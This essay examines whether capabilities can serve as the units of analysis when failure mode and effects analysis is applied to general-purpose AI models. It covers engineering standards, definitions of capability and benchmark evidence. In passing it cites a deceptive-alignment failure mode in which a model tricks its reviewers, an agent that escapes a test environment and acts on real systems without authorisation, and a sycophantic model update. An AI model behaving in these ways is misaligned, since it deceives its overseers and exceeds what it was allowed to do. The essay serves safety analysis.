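# Capabilities as units of analysis in failure mode and effects analysis of general-purpose AI models

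## How FMEA works and what it needs from its units

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a system could fail before it does. An analyst divides the system into units, lists the ways each unit can fail, and traces how each failure would affect the rest of the system. The result is a worksheet, a table in which each row describes one way one unit can fail. The US military issued the first FMEA procedure in November 1949. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's online guide *FMEA/FMECA*, NASA and the aerospace industry used the method during the Apollo programme in the 1960s. Carmakers and other industries adopted it later.

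FMEA is awkward to apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because they can do many kinds of task, have no single stated use, and don't divide into parts like pumps and valves. Several authors have therefore proposed dividing a model by its capabilities, which are roughly the things it can do. Whether that can work depends on what FMEA requires of a unit, and engineers settled those requirements with much simpler objects in mind.

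### From units to actions

Two standards set out the procedure. The older is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), or MIL-STD-1629A. The newer is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60812, whose third edition BSI published in Britain as *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018). The C in FMECA stands for criticality, a ranking of failures by severity and often by likelihood. Many engineers now use the two abbreviations interchangeably.

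The analyst first sets the system's boundary, then divides the system into smaller and smaller units. A ship, for example, has a ballast system, which has valves, each with a stem and a seat. The analyst must judge how far down to go. In *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand advise starting as high as possible and breaking a unit down further only if its failure would have unacceptable consequences. They note that an analysis that starts with the smallest parts will be complete but may waste effort and money.

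Each unit then needs a function with limits. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. Four failure modes follow from that requirement: no output, too little output, too much output, and output that fluctuates too much. If the target is 105 litres a minute and the pump delivers 103, that is an error but not a failure, because the output is still within the limits. The Department of Defense supplies a checklist to apply to every function, so that analysts don't stop looking for failure modes too early. It includes operating too soon, failing to operate on time, working intermittently, failing to stop, losing output and giving degraded output. The last entry covers any failure peculiar to the system.

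For each failure mode, the analyst lists the probable causes and traces the effects on the unit, the next level up, and the whole system. The rest of the row covers how an operator would notice the failure, what already limits the damage, how bad the worst outcome could be, and what the designers should do about it. Here is one row for a shutdown valve. The 15-second limit comes from Lundteigen and Rausand, and the other entries are illustrative.

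| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Shutdown valve on the outlet of a fuel pump |
| Function | Stop the flow within 15 seconds of a signal to close |
| Operating mode | Standby (the valve stands open while the pump runs) |
| Failure mode | Valve still open 15 seconds after the signal |
| Cause | Corrosion has jammed the stem |
| Local effect | Fuel keeps flowing through the valve |
| System effect | Fuel keeps feeding a leak or fire downstream |
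| Detection | No sign in normal running; a closing test reveals it |
| Existing safeguard | A second valve in series |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Action | Test the closing time every month; fit a corrosion-resistant stem |

The second valve is deliberately left out of the severity entry because the Department of Defense grades each failure by its worst potential consequence. Its scale runs from catastrophic (death, or loss of the whole weapon system) through critical and marginal to minor, where the only result is unscheduled repair. Some industries also rank severity, likelihood and the chance of detection, often from 1 to 10, and combine the ranks into a risk priority number. This number helps an engineer decide which row to deal with first, but it can't show whether a row is missing.

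### Parts or functions

The Department of Defense standard describes two ways to list the units. In the hardware approach, the analyst lists individual items from schematics and drawings and asks how each could fail, usually working from the smallest parts upward. In the functional approach, the analyst lists what the system and its items have to do, treats each function as an output, and asks how that output could go wrong. This approach suits systems whose individual items can't be identified, or systems so complex that the analyst has to work from the top down. The standard allows a mixture of the two for complex systems, and either approach can start at any level.

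Hardware and functional analyses are more similar than they sound, because a hardware worksheet also has a function column. The valve row above, for example, comes from a hardware analysis but still depends on the valve's function. The two approaches differ in where the list of units comes from. A hardware analyst takes it from a drawing that someone else made to build the system, while a functional analyst has to write it.

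Lundteigen and Rausand say that the hardware analysis is complete because it considers every component, while the functional analysis "will not necessarily be complete". With a parts list, an analyst can be sure that every valve has a row, but not that the rows cover every way in which a valve can fail. The Department of Defense in effect admits this by leaving the last entry in its checklist open. Even with a parts list, then, an analyst can support only half of a completeness claim, which is the claim that an analysis has found all the failure modes or hazards that matter. (A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, whether or not anything has failed.) In a functional analysis, the analyst also cannot be sure that every function has a row.

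Practice has nonetheless moved towards functions. The 1980 standard excludes software, whereas IEC 60812, in the BSI edition, covers hardware, software, processes, human action and the interfaces between them. Its procedure is to divide an item or process into elements and identify functions and performance standards for each. Its worked examples include software for a blood sugar calculator and the ordering of a drug from a pharmacy, where there is no machine to divide into parts. FMEA by capability develops from this functional approach. It takes its rows from what a model does, and it shares the approach's weakness on completeness.

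### Five conditions on a unit

The rules in these standards imply five conditions for units, and a worksheet can count as complete only to the extent that its units meet them. This matters most to a developer who wants to base a safety case on the worksheet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

First, analysts must be able to tell the units apart and count them. The Department of Defense calls for every row to have an identification number that ties it to a block in a diagram of the system, under one consistent numbering scheme. This matters because if two units overlap, the same failure appears twice under different names, and a reader cannot check whether another failure was missed because neither unit covers it.

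Second, FMEA needs a closed list of units. The Department of Defense requires the final report to name every item that the analysts left out and give a reason for each omission, which they can't do without first knowing the whole list. The UK Ministry of Defence restricts FMEA to well-defined systems and lists as a drawback that the method needs a hierarchical drawing of the system, which the analyst usually has to produce before starting.

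The third condition is that the list of units stays fixed while the analysis is in force. A valve may corrode, but it remains the same valve with the same row, and a pump does not gain a second outlet between inspections. When engineers change the design, the Department of Defense expects them to update the FMEA to match. This works because people decide on hardware design changes and record them.

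Fourth, each unit needs a stated function. Lundteigen and Rausand write that failure always relates to a required function, and the Department of Defense has the contractor define failure by performance parameters and allowable limits for each output. Without the 15-second limit in the valve row, an analyst could not tell whether a valve that closes in 40 seconds has failed.

The fifth condition is that analysts can, for the most part, study failures one at a time, treating each as the only one in the system. A system of 50 units with four failure modes each gives 200 rows, but it has 19,600 pairs of failures in different units and about 1.25 million triples. No team can work through those by hand, so the single-failure assumption keeps the method usable.

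The Department of Defense allows exceptions to the assumption, and two of them apply to the valve. Its failure is hidden in normal operation, so the analyst must also consider a second failure that could combine with it, such as a jam in the other valve. It is also a safety device, so the analyst must assume that the event that calls for it, here the leak, has happened. Analysts must also identify any other multiple failures that could have catastrophic or critical results, though the standard gives no procedure for finding them. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that analysts may miss important combinations because they generally consider failures one at a time, and it sees the technique's main use as checking that no single component failure can cause a catastrophe.

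FMEA works reasonably well for chain reactions. The Ministry reproduces part of a real worksheet for a ship's ballast system, in which one row covers the grid over the sea chest, the opening through which the ship takes in water. If the grid gives way, debris can enter and block the control valves and suction pipes further along, and the tanks do not fill. This fits in one row because all the effects follow from a single failure. FMEA works less well when two things that are each tolerable, or that nobody would call failures, cause harm together.

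### What analysts of AI have used as units

A neural network is literally made of parts. Its layers contain numerical weights, billions of them in a large model. Anyone with the file can count the weights, and the list is closed and stays fixed until somebody retrains the model, so the first three conditions hold about as well as they do for a pump. The fourth condition is not met because nobody assigned a function to any individual weight, so nobody can write down what it would mean for one to fail. The fifth is not met either, since the model's behaviour depends on very many weights acting together.

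A hardware FMEA depends on a drawing of the system, and no such drawing exists for a general-purpose AI model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how developers make these models. An optimisation procedure fits the model to data, so developers have no blueprint of its internal logic, as they might if engineers had assembled it from components that humans designed and can interpret one by one. According to the paper, interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, had produced only limited results.

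One response is to analyse the whole deployed system, which does have recognisable parts, and treat the model as one of them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) do this in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, using a method they call AI-FMEA. They sort failures into four diagnostic levels. Level 1 covers technical components: the model, its data pipeline, the retrieval layer that fetches documents for it, and the infrastructure that serves it. Level 2 covers the operational loop of an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools. Each of the agent's outputs may look plausible while it picks the wrong tool, relies on outdated memory or retries endlessly. Level 3 covers conduct, such as an agent doing something nobody authorised. Level 4 covers networks of agents and their governance, where facts can be lost as one agent summarises for the next.

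The worksheet has twelve rows. An engineer running an agent could immediately use the row for unsafe actions, at levels 2 and 3. It lists the typical causes as ambiguous operating instructions, excess permissions, a mistaken target and no way to roll an action back. The warning signs include attempts to reach credentials or make a destructive call. The controls include minimal permissions and an independent gate that checks each action before it takes effect.

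The table is a much weaker basis for a completeness claim. Its rows start from failure modes, and it has no columns for the unit, its function, effects or severity, although Pan and colleagues discuss severity at length elsewhere in the paper. It therefore gives readers twelve kinds of failure but no list of units they could use to look for missing ones. The four levels can't serve as that list either, because at least six of the twelve rows span two or more levels. Pan and colleagues intend this overlap. They describe the levels as complementary perspectives, giving the example of an agent under a cybersecurity evaluation that finds a way out of its test environment (level 1), carries on past the intended boundary (level 2), affects real systems without authorisation (level 3) and so exposes weak oversight of the test (level 4). The overlap helps with diagnosing an incident, but it breaks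 the first condition if the levels are to be counted as units.

Pan and colleagues also supply evidence that the third and fifth conditions are hard to meet even for the whole system. They argue that reliability evidence holds only for the exact configuration that produced it, so a change to a prompt, a tool or a document collection requires retesting whatever it affects. They also describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The technician does the wrong thing, yet no component seems to have failed when examined alone, so an analyst filling in a worksheet one component at a time could easily miss the failure.

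Touzet and colleagues stay closer to the classical row. Their table of example risk analyses includes an FMEA entry whose "component" is an AI system's alignment mechanism, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the outputs human reviewers prefer. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The cause is that training rewarded outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is that the system autonomously takes harmful actions that cause economic or physical damage. The FMECA version rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low.

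The entry reads naturally and shows that the format can describe a serious AI risk. But its unit is strange, because reinforcement learning from human feedback is something developers do to a model during training, and no separate piece of the finished model corresponds to it. It is also unclear what the other components would be. They might include pre-training or the filter that screens user requests, but nothing determines where the list would end. A one-row illustration in a survey of methods doesn't have to resolve this, but anyone who tried to add more rows would face the same difficulty.

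Capabilities are the next candidate, and one published method, the Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI framework, already uses them to organise its search for failures. One practical advantage is that developers already test for capabilities. Touzet and colleagues observe that publicly available attempts to estimate AI risk consist largely of such measurements. They caution that a capability is a source of risk rather than a risk itself, and that a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) probably reflects several capabilities at once. The second caution bears on whether capabilities can be told apart and counted.

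The functions engineers are used to analyzing also have written requirements, such as that a valve must close within 15 seconds, which define what counts as a failure. Much of what a general-purpose model can do emerged from training without anyone specifying it, so a capability comes with no such limit for judging when its performance is a failure.

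## What counts as one capability

To list a model's capabilities, an analyst needs a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Without such a rule, one analyst might list "arithmetic" as a single capability while another lists each kind of arithmetic problem separately, and neither would be wrong. AI researchers use the word "capability" in at least six senses, which lead to different lists for the same model.

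### Capability and its neighbours

Suppose a company connects a language model to its accounts software to handle suppliers' invoices. Checking the total on an invoice against the order is a task, a definite piece of work with a right result. The model needs knowledge for this, such as the current rate of sales tax, and skills that many other tasks also require, such as multiplying a price by a quantity. Its capability is that it can correctly work out what the company owes from a legible invoice and the matching order. Permission to send money from the company's bank account is an affordance, a feature of the surroundings that lets the system act. The model's propensity is how likely it is, in ordinary operation, to check the total before paying without being told to.

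In practice, a model's permissions, knowledge, skills and tendencies can vary separately. If the bank withdraws the model's permission, the model can still work out what the company owes. If the government raises the tax rate, the model's knowledge goes out of date, but it can still multiply as well as before. A model that checks totals perfectly on request may seldom check them otherwise. The distinction between a skill and a capability is the least firm. Authors often use the two words interchangeably, and the difference is mostly one of size, so an analyst has to decide how broad a capability is before counting any.

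### Six definitions

The most common definition of a capability is success on a type of task. By this definition, a model can do arithmetic if it gets arithmetic questions right. Researchers usually check this with a benchmark, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is the capability, and the score is only evidence of it. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

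Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, state the task definition more carefully: a model has a capability if, under some conditions, such as a particular prompt and settings, it reliably succeeds across a range of questions. They suggest that machine-learning researchers generally think of capabilities this way, but they reject the definition because a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything. As a more realistic case, they cite a test of causal reasoning in which GPT-4 turned out to have memorised most of a standard dataset of causes and effects.

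Their alternative is, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. An output counts as an attempt at addition if addition explains it better than anything else does, and they don't claim that models literally try to do things. They propose testing whether the output changes when the researcher changes something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign. The model instructed to output 57 fails because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. The researcher discards every output that fails, measures success on the rest, and repeats this under several sets of conditions. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one set, it has the capability.

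This conditional definition separates capability from propensity. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training usually makes a model much less likely to attempt hate speech but does not change how often it succeeds when it tries, so the capability remains. They admit that perfectly effective training poses a difficulty. The model would never attempt hate speech under any prompt, and most people would say that it had lost the capability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Their test also has gaps. In translation, for instance, they think any change to the input may be relevant, so the researcher may have no irrelevant features to vary.

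Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, want a definition of capability precise enough to support a safety claim such as "this model lacks that dangerous capability", and they describe several candidates. One is the domain definition, "model f has capability g over domain A", or in symbols *f*|<sub>A</sub> ≈ *g*, where *f* is the model, *g* is the function it should compute, such as addition, and A is the set of inputs on which the two approximately agree, such as the integers. A benchmark tests only some inputs in A, so a researcher needs a further argument to cover the rest, for example that the model's output changes smoothly from one input to the next.

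A second candidate in the same paper is a function implemented inside the network. Researchers call the part of a network that carries out a particular computation a circuit. On this definition, a model can add if it contains any circuit that adds, even if ordinary prompts never activate it. This would suit safety work well because it could reveal a capability before anyone had found a way to bring it out. However, researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives addition and the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge as examples, and finds no comparable results for broad capabilities such as reasoning. (Anwar and colleagues also consider treating capabilities as statistical factors that explain benchmark scores across many models.)

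Software engineers use the word differently. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) defines a capability as a fine-grained specification of behaviour that people expect from a model. In its example, a self-driving car's pedestrian detector should recognise people in wheelchairs, cope with extreme weather and detect people of all ages. Engineers measure a failure rate for each capability rather than treating a single miss as a bug, as they might in ordinary software. Of the six definitions, this is the closest to a function in FMEA because it includes a requirement. But a capability is listed only if somebody thinks to specify it, so a dangerous one, such as helping to make a nerve agent, would be missing unless an engineer added it as something to prevent.

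Finally, a capability can be an action that a system can take with its tools, such as sending an email or running code, which is how Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) uses the word. Research on automated planning defines such capabilities more exactly. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes each capability by its preconditions, which must hold before the system can act, and its effects. For paying an invoice, the preconditions might be that a manager has approved it and the account holds enough money, and the effect is that the supplier has the money. The method learns these descriptions by questioning the system with the help of a simulator, but it starts from a given set of capabilities, so it doesn't help an analyst find them.

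### Arithmetic, a special prompt and a calculator

The domain definition allows arithmetic to be counted as any number of capabilities. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and adding the units digits requires a carry in 3,645 of them. A model that always adds correctly without this carry, and four times in five with it, would score 91% overall. An analyst could accurately say that the model has one slightly unreliable capability, or that it has one perfect capability and one weak one, and could divide the domain further. If a model matches addition at every point of a domain, it also matches addition on every part of that domain, so each part gives another true statement of the form "*f* has capability *g* over A".

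Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, assess capability narrowly, one problem at a time. They count a problem as beyond a model if an attempt has less than about a 2.3% chance of success, and as within reach if the chance is 12.5% or more. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves a five-step problem only 0.24% of the time, so the problem is beyond it. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the model solves the problem 16.8% of the time, which puts it within reach.

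To test this, they trained models only on single operations in four algebraic systems, including a disguised version of the integers and one based on Rubik's cube, and then gave them problems with two to five operations. Success rates on these problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues conclude that training gave the models a new capability. Another analyst could say, from the same numbers, that the models had the capability all along and became more reliable at it, so the count of capabilities depends on where the analyst sets the threshold.

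A middle course is to sort test questions by their features. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, define a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over a "capability slice", a group of questions that share the information available, the type of task, the operations needed and the form of the answer. Arithmetic in a clear word problem would belong to a different slice from arithmetic on a messy table. Once someone fixes the labels for each feature, the list of slices is finite, but it can grow quickly. Ten labels for each of the four features would allow 10,000 slices.

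Circuits could in principle show whether two tasks use one capability, without anyone having to choose labels. If the same circuit did the sums in both the word problem and the table, they would be one capability. But Anwar and colleagues say it is still an open research question what exactly it means for a model to use the same capability on two tasks. They warn that two benchmarks that look different may draw on one capability, in which case counting by benchmark would count it twice.

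Suppose a model solves a kind of logic puzzle only when the prompt opens with a particular sentence. Under the task definition as Harding and Sharadin state it, the model has the capability, because one set of conditions is enough. Their own definition should give the same result, since they treat the prompt as one of the conditions that may vary. But their test for attempts suggests the opposite, because rewording a question is the kind of change that should not affect the answer. The researcher can avoid the conflict by keeping the opening sentence and rewording only the rest, but must then choose which words to keep.

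This case is simpler under the other definitions. An analyst using the domain definition can restrict A to prompts that begin with the sentence. The action definition treats the sentence as a precondition, and Yang and colleagues' definition counts every failure under another wording toward the failure rate. Under the circuit definition, the model has the capability if it contains a circuit for solving the puzzles, regardless of the prompt's wording.

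It can also be unclear whether a special prompt reveals a capability or teaches one. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a model that can add but cannot multiply until a prompt explains in detail how to multiply by repeated addition. A risk analyst may not need to decide which happened. If the capability is harmful, one working prompt is enough to put it on the list, because a user might find that prompt. If a company wants to rely on the capability, the model has to show it with the prompts its staff will actually write. Harding and Sharadin likewise accept that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that a single success may be cause for concern for some harmful ones.

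When a model uses a tool, it can be unclear whether a capability belongs to the model or to the two combined. A model that often gets long multiplications wrong may get nearly all of them right with a calculator. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. They count everything else, including content filters and tools, as conditions. They regard this as largely a convention, and suggest treating anything that stays fixed across all of a model's evaluations as part of the model. By that rule, a calculator is part of the model if it is permanently attached, but not if users can switch it off. They also consider a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output of some kind. The model keeps its general capability to produce such outputs, but the filtered system that people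 use lacks it.

Anwar and colleagues suggest using game theory to divide the credit between a model and its tools. One candidate is the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could join. Suppose the model alone gets 20% of multiplications right, the calculator alone gets none because nothing operates it, and together they get 99%. The model adds 20 points if it joins first and 99 if it joins second, so its share is 59.5 points. The calculator adds 0 or 79, so its share is 39.5. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether this or another formula is right. The shares are of little use for FMEA, since an accountant who relies on the answers needs to know how the model and calculator fail together. It's more practical to name the tools in the description of the unit and to write a new description when they change.

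### An early experiment with eight capabilities

In 2022, Yang and colleagues tried out their definition on a system much simpler than a general-purpose model. They fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. All 100 versions learned from reviews of home and kitchen products and did about equally well on them, but they differed in how well they handled ten other kinds of review, such as those of films and television. The researchers wanted to know whether tests of particular capabilities could predict those differences.

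The researchers took eight capabilities from earlier work on sentiment analysis and tested each on reviews that contained certain keywords. "Comparative", for instance, covered reviews with "better", "worse" or "than". They then fitted a statistical model to predict accuracy on each new kind of review, with and without the capability results. Adding those results significantly improved the prediction for five of the ten kinds. Randomly chosen groups of reviews gave no similar improvement, so the capability results reflected something real about the models.

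However, they were poor units for counting. Two of the eight were versions of negation. One used the keywords "not" and "n't" and covered 51.6% of the reviews. The other used "no", "never", "nothing" and similar words and covered 18.7%. The two lists share no keywords, but both are reasonable ways to find negation, so a reader could count seven capabilities or eight. The eight percentages add up to 194.3, so the average review fell under almost two capabilities. For example, a review with the phrase "not at all" counts as both negation and an "amplifier", because "at all" is on the amplifier list.

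Yang and colleagues also report that some capabilities were so closely correlated that a second added little information to the first. Models that did better on some other capabilities did worse overall or on new kinds of review. Yang and colleagues leave open how finely to divide capabilities, noting that "negation" contains narrower ones such as handling double negatives. These problems arose even though the model had one stated job and specialists had supplied a short list of capabilities. An analyst has much less guidance for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

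### Whether tests can tell capabilities apart

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, that is, whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. AI researchers have recently begun to ask the same of benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Some 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. In 61% of cases the target was a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which includes recognising what a user wants and producing output in a set format. If an analyst listed capabilities by the names these benchmarks use, a single entry would often cover several capabilities, with no agreed boundary around them.

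Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether differently named benchmarks measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or gave unreliable results, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate capabilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Of the four capabilities in the study (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), only summarisation was distinct from the others.

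In a second analysis, the researchers predicted which questions a model would get right on each pair of benchmarks, first from a single ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores should help most when the benchmarks measure different things. They improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy, which runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), by 0.016 on average for two reasoning benchmarks and by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark.

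The clearest separation was between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, where using separate scores gave an improvement of 0.062. But these are propensities rather than capabilities. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so a single tendency towards caution might explain both results.

In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the form of a model's answers misled engineers about its reasoning ability. Further training cut the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 47%, to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because the training had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. When the engineers restored the signal and kept the training data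 the same, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training. An FMEA that listed the low score as a failure of reasoning would have put it under the wrong unit of analysis.

Desai and colleagues' results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are one capability. The researchers acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make strong models do well on everything. Two capabilities can also be correlated across many models without depending on each other within one. Pupils who do well in French often do well in German, yet a pupil can pass one exam and fail the other. FMEA needs units that can fail separately, and rankings of models can't show whether two capabilities do. The results do show that having benchmarks with different names is not enough reason to treat two capabilities as separate.

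Freiesleben thinks researchers should start with a theory of capabilities before building any tests. The theory would state which tasks make up each capability and how the capabilities should relate to one another. Researchers would then test models on the tasks, combine the scores and check whether the correlations match the theory. He proposes starting with a well-established theory of human intelligence, in which reasoning is a broad capability that combines tasks such as continuing a number sequence and should correlate with working memory. He accepts that this theory may not fit language models. When the scores and the theory disagree, he sees no straightforward way to tell which is wrong, though he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

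This approach would give researchers a shared list with reasons behind it, which current benchmarks lack. It suits FMEA less well than measurement, because each capability is defined by its relations to the others. A valve, by contrast, is the same component whether or not the pump next to it is on the list. If researchers revise their definition of working memory, they also change the definition of reasoning, and an analyst would have to recheck rows that seemed finished.

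### Which definitions give countable units

None of the six definitions gives an analyst a ready-made list of capabilities comparable to a list of a pump's parts. The definitions differ in what distinguishes one capability from another and in who must make that distinction.

| Definition | What separates two capabilities | Can an analyst count them? |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a type of task | How the tester groups the questions | Only after fixing the groups |
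| Agreement with a function over a domain | The function and the set of inputs | Only after dividing the inputs without overlaps |
| Function inside the network | Different circuits | In principle, but no such list exists for a large model |
| Success when the model tries | Nothing in the definition; the tester names the capability first | No |
| Specification of expected behaviour | The text of the specification | Yes, though entries may overlap |
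| Action with tools | Preconditions and effects | Yes, for a fixed set of tools |

Actions are the easiest to count because an engineer can read the tools and permissions off the system's configuration. The resulting list leaves out harm a model can do with words alone, such as by giving dangerous medical advice. Its entries also range from fairly narrow ones, such as "send an email", to "run code", which covers almost anything a computer can do.

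The definitions work better in combination. An analyst can write each unit as a specification, limit it to a stated domain and name the tools. For the accounts system, one unit might read: "Given a legible invoice in English with no more than 50 lines, the matching order and a calculator, state the amount owed." Harding and Sharadin's test could then help show whether the model has that capability or only appears to. A dangerous capability can have an entry in the same form, with a note that the developer wants to prevent it. Units like these can carry numbers in a worksheet, but the analyst chooses the boundaries between them, so the worksheet should give the reason for each one. A reviewer can then look for gaps and overlaps between neighbouring entries.

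## What it means for a capability to fail

In FMEA, whether a unit has failed depends on what somebody requires of it. The entry *failure* (2017) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". This describes a pump that wears out, but it fits a language model badly, because a model's weights don't wear out and a model that has never multiplied long numbers reliably hasn't lost any ability. Electropedia's *failure* (2020) gives a similar definition, with a note that it doesn't apply to items that consist only of software.

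The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial software, reproduces a wider definition of failure from the safety standard IEC 61508. This definition also includes operation "in any way other than as required", so a unit that never worked properly can still fail. Applying it still depends on a stated requirement, and nobody has stated one for most of what a general-purpose model can do.

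### Substitutes for a specification

According to *CAPE* (2025), software engineers have specifications and can tell exactly what broke, while language models have "benchmarks, preferences, and hope".

One substitute, which Yang and colleagues call a soft lower bound, is an expected behaviour with a tolerated failure rate. Somebody still has to choose the rate, and low rates take many tests to demonstrate. Suppose a hospital will accept one faulty summary in 1,000. A model with exactly that failure rate would pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 2,995. To be 95% confident that a model meets the limit, the hospital would therefore need it to pass about 3,000 representative test cases without a failure.

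The other substitute is a requirement that comes with a particular deployment. A bank's rules on investment advice apply to any system that gives such advice, whatever its developer intended. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, turned written rules like these into tests. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including financial regulations, AI transparency laws and the behaviour specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models. For each obligation they kept, they generated four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. Another AI model judged the answers.

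The regulations supplied few usable requirements. A panel of three AI models found that 68% of the obligations in the developers' specifications were ones an assistant could obey or break in a single response or action, compared with only 25.4% of those in the financial conduct rules. Many laws bind the company instead of the system. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. An analyst has to translate that duty into something the model should do before recording a failure in a worksheet.

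Developers' own specifications are more useful for deciding whether a capability has failed. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, and *SpecEval* (2025) could describe the change as contrary to OpenAI's published specification. Without that specification, users who enjoyed the flattery and users who didn't could have disagreed about whether anything had failed.

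Even with a written requirement, the failure rate depends on how an analyst counts failures. Rhodes and Singer found that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that apply to it in OpenAI's specification. If each rule is tested with four prompts and a model breaks every rule on exactly one of them, it fails 25% of the prompts but 100% of the rules. Counting by rule is better for a worksheet if a single breach could do serious damage. The failure rate also depends on the judge. When the researchers had two other AI models score the same answers, the ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but one model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such scores are therefore more reliable for choosing between two models than for deciding whether either meets a fixed limit.

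Failure rates also change over the course of a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares how often 15 models violated its requirements in their opening answers and in longer exchanges. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.73, so opening answers are a fair but incomplete guide to the rest of a conversation.

### CheckList and its successors

Testers can find some failures without a full specification. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called CheckList. At the time, most language models did one job, such as judging whether a review was positive. CheckList arranges tests in a table. The rows are linguistic capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation and understanding the order of events, and the columns are three types of test.

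A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. For example, a model should not classify "The food is not poor" as negative. In an invariance test, the tester changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the city named in a complaint to an airline, and the model fails if its answer changes. In a directional expectation test, the change should either move the answer in a known direction or leave it unchanged. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet, for instance, should not make the model rate it as more positive.

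Invariance and directional tests work without a list of correct answers. For example, a tester who hasn't decided what the verdict on a complaint should be can still know that it shouldn't depend on the city. An analyst can use such a test as a partial requirement where a full one would be hard to write.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on the sentiment analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in 2019. Google's service failed 54.2% of the tests like "The food is not poor", and it scored tweets as noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time when a negative phrase was added. All three services failed at least 90% of the tests in which the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Ordinary benchmarks could hide such failures. A version of BERT scored 91.5% on benchmark sentences containing negation, yet it failed many of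 the simple negation tests.

Two studies also tested whether CheckList helps other people find failures. In the first, a Microsoft team used it for about five hours and found many unknown bugs in a service that the team and its customers had already tested extensively. In the second, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those who received short descriptions of the capabilities found 5.5, and those who also received templates for writing tests found 6.2. Most of the gain therefore came from the list of capabilities. Each group had only six people, but this is direct evidence that such a list can help testers find failures they would otherwise miss.

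CheckList's results for commercial models are now out of date, but its types of test are still in use. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) adapted its methods of altering inputs to large language models. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò et al., 2026) gave seven openly available models 19 science problems in eight versions, including the original wording. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave answers of similar quality 79.6% of the time. Hermes-4-70B did so only 50.7% of the time, but its answers were closer to the reference solutions on average.

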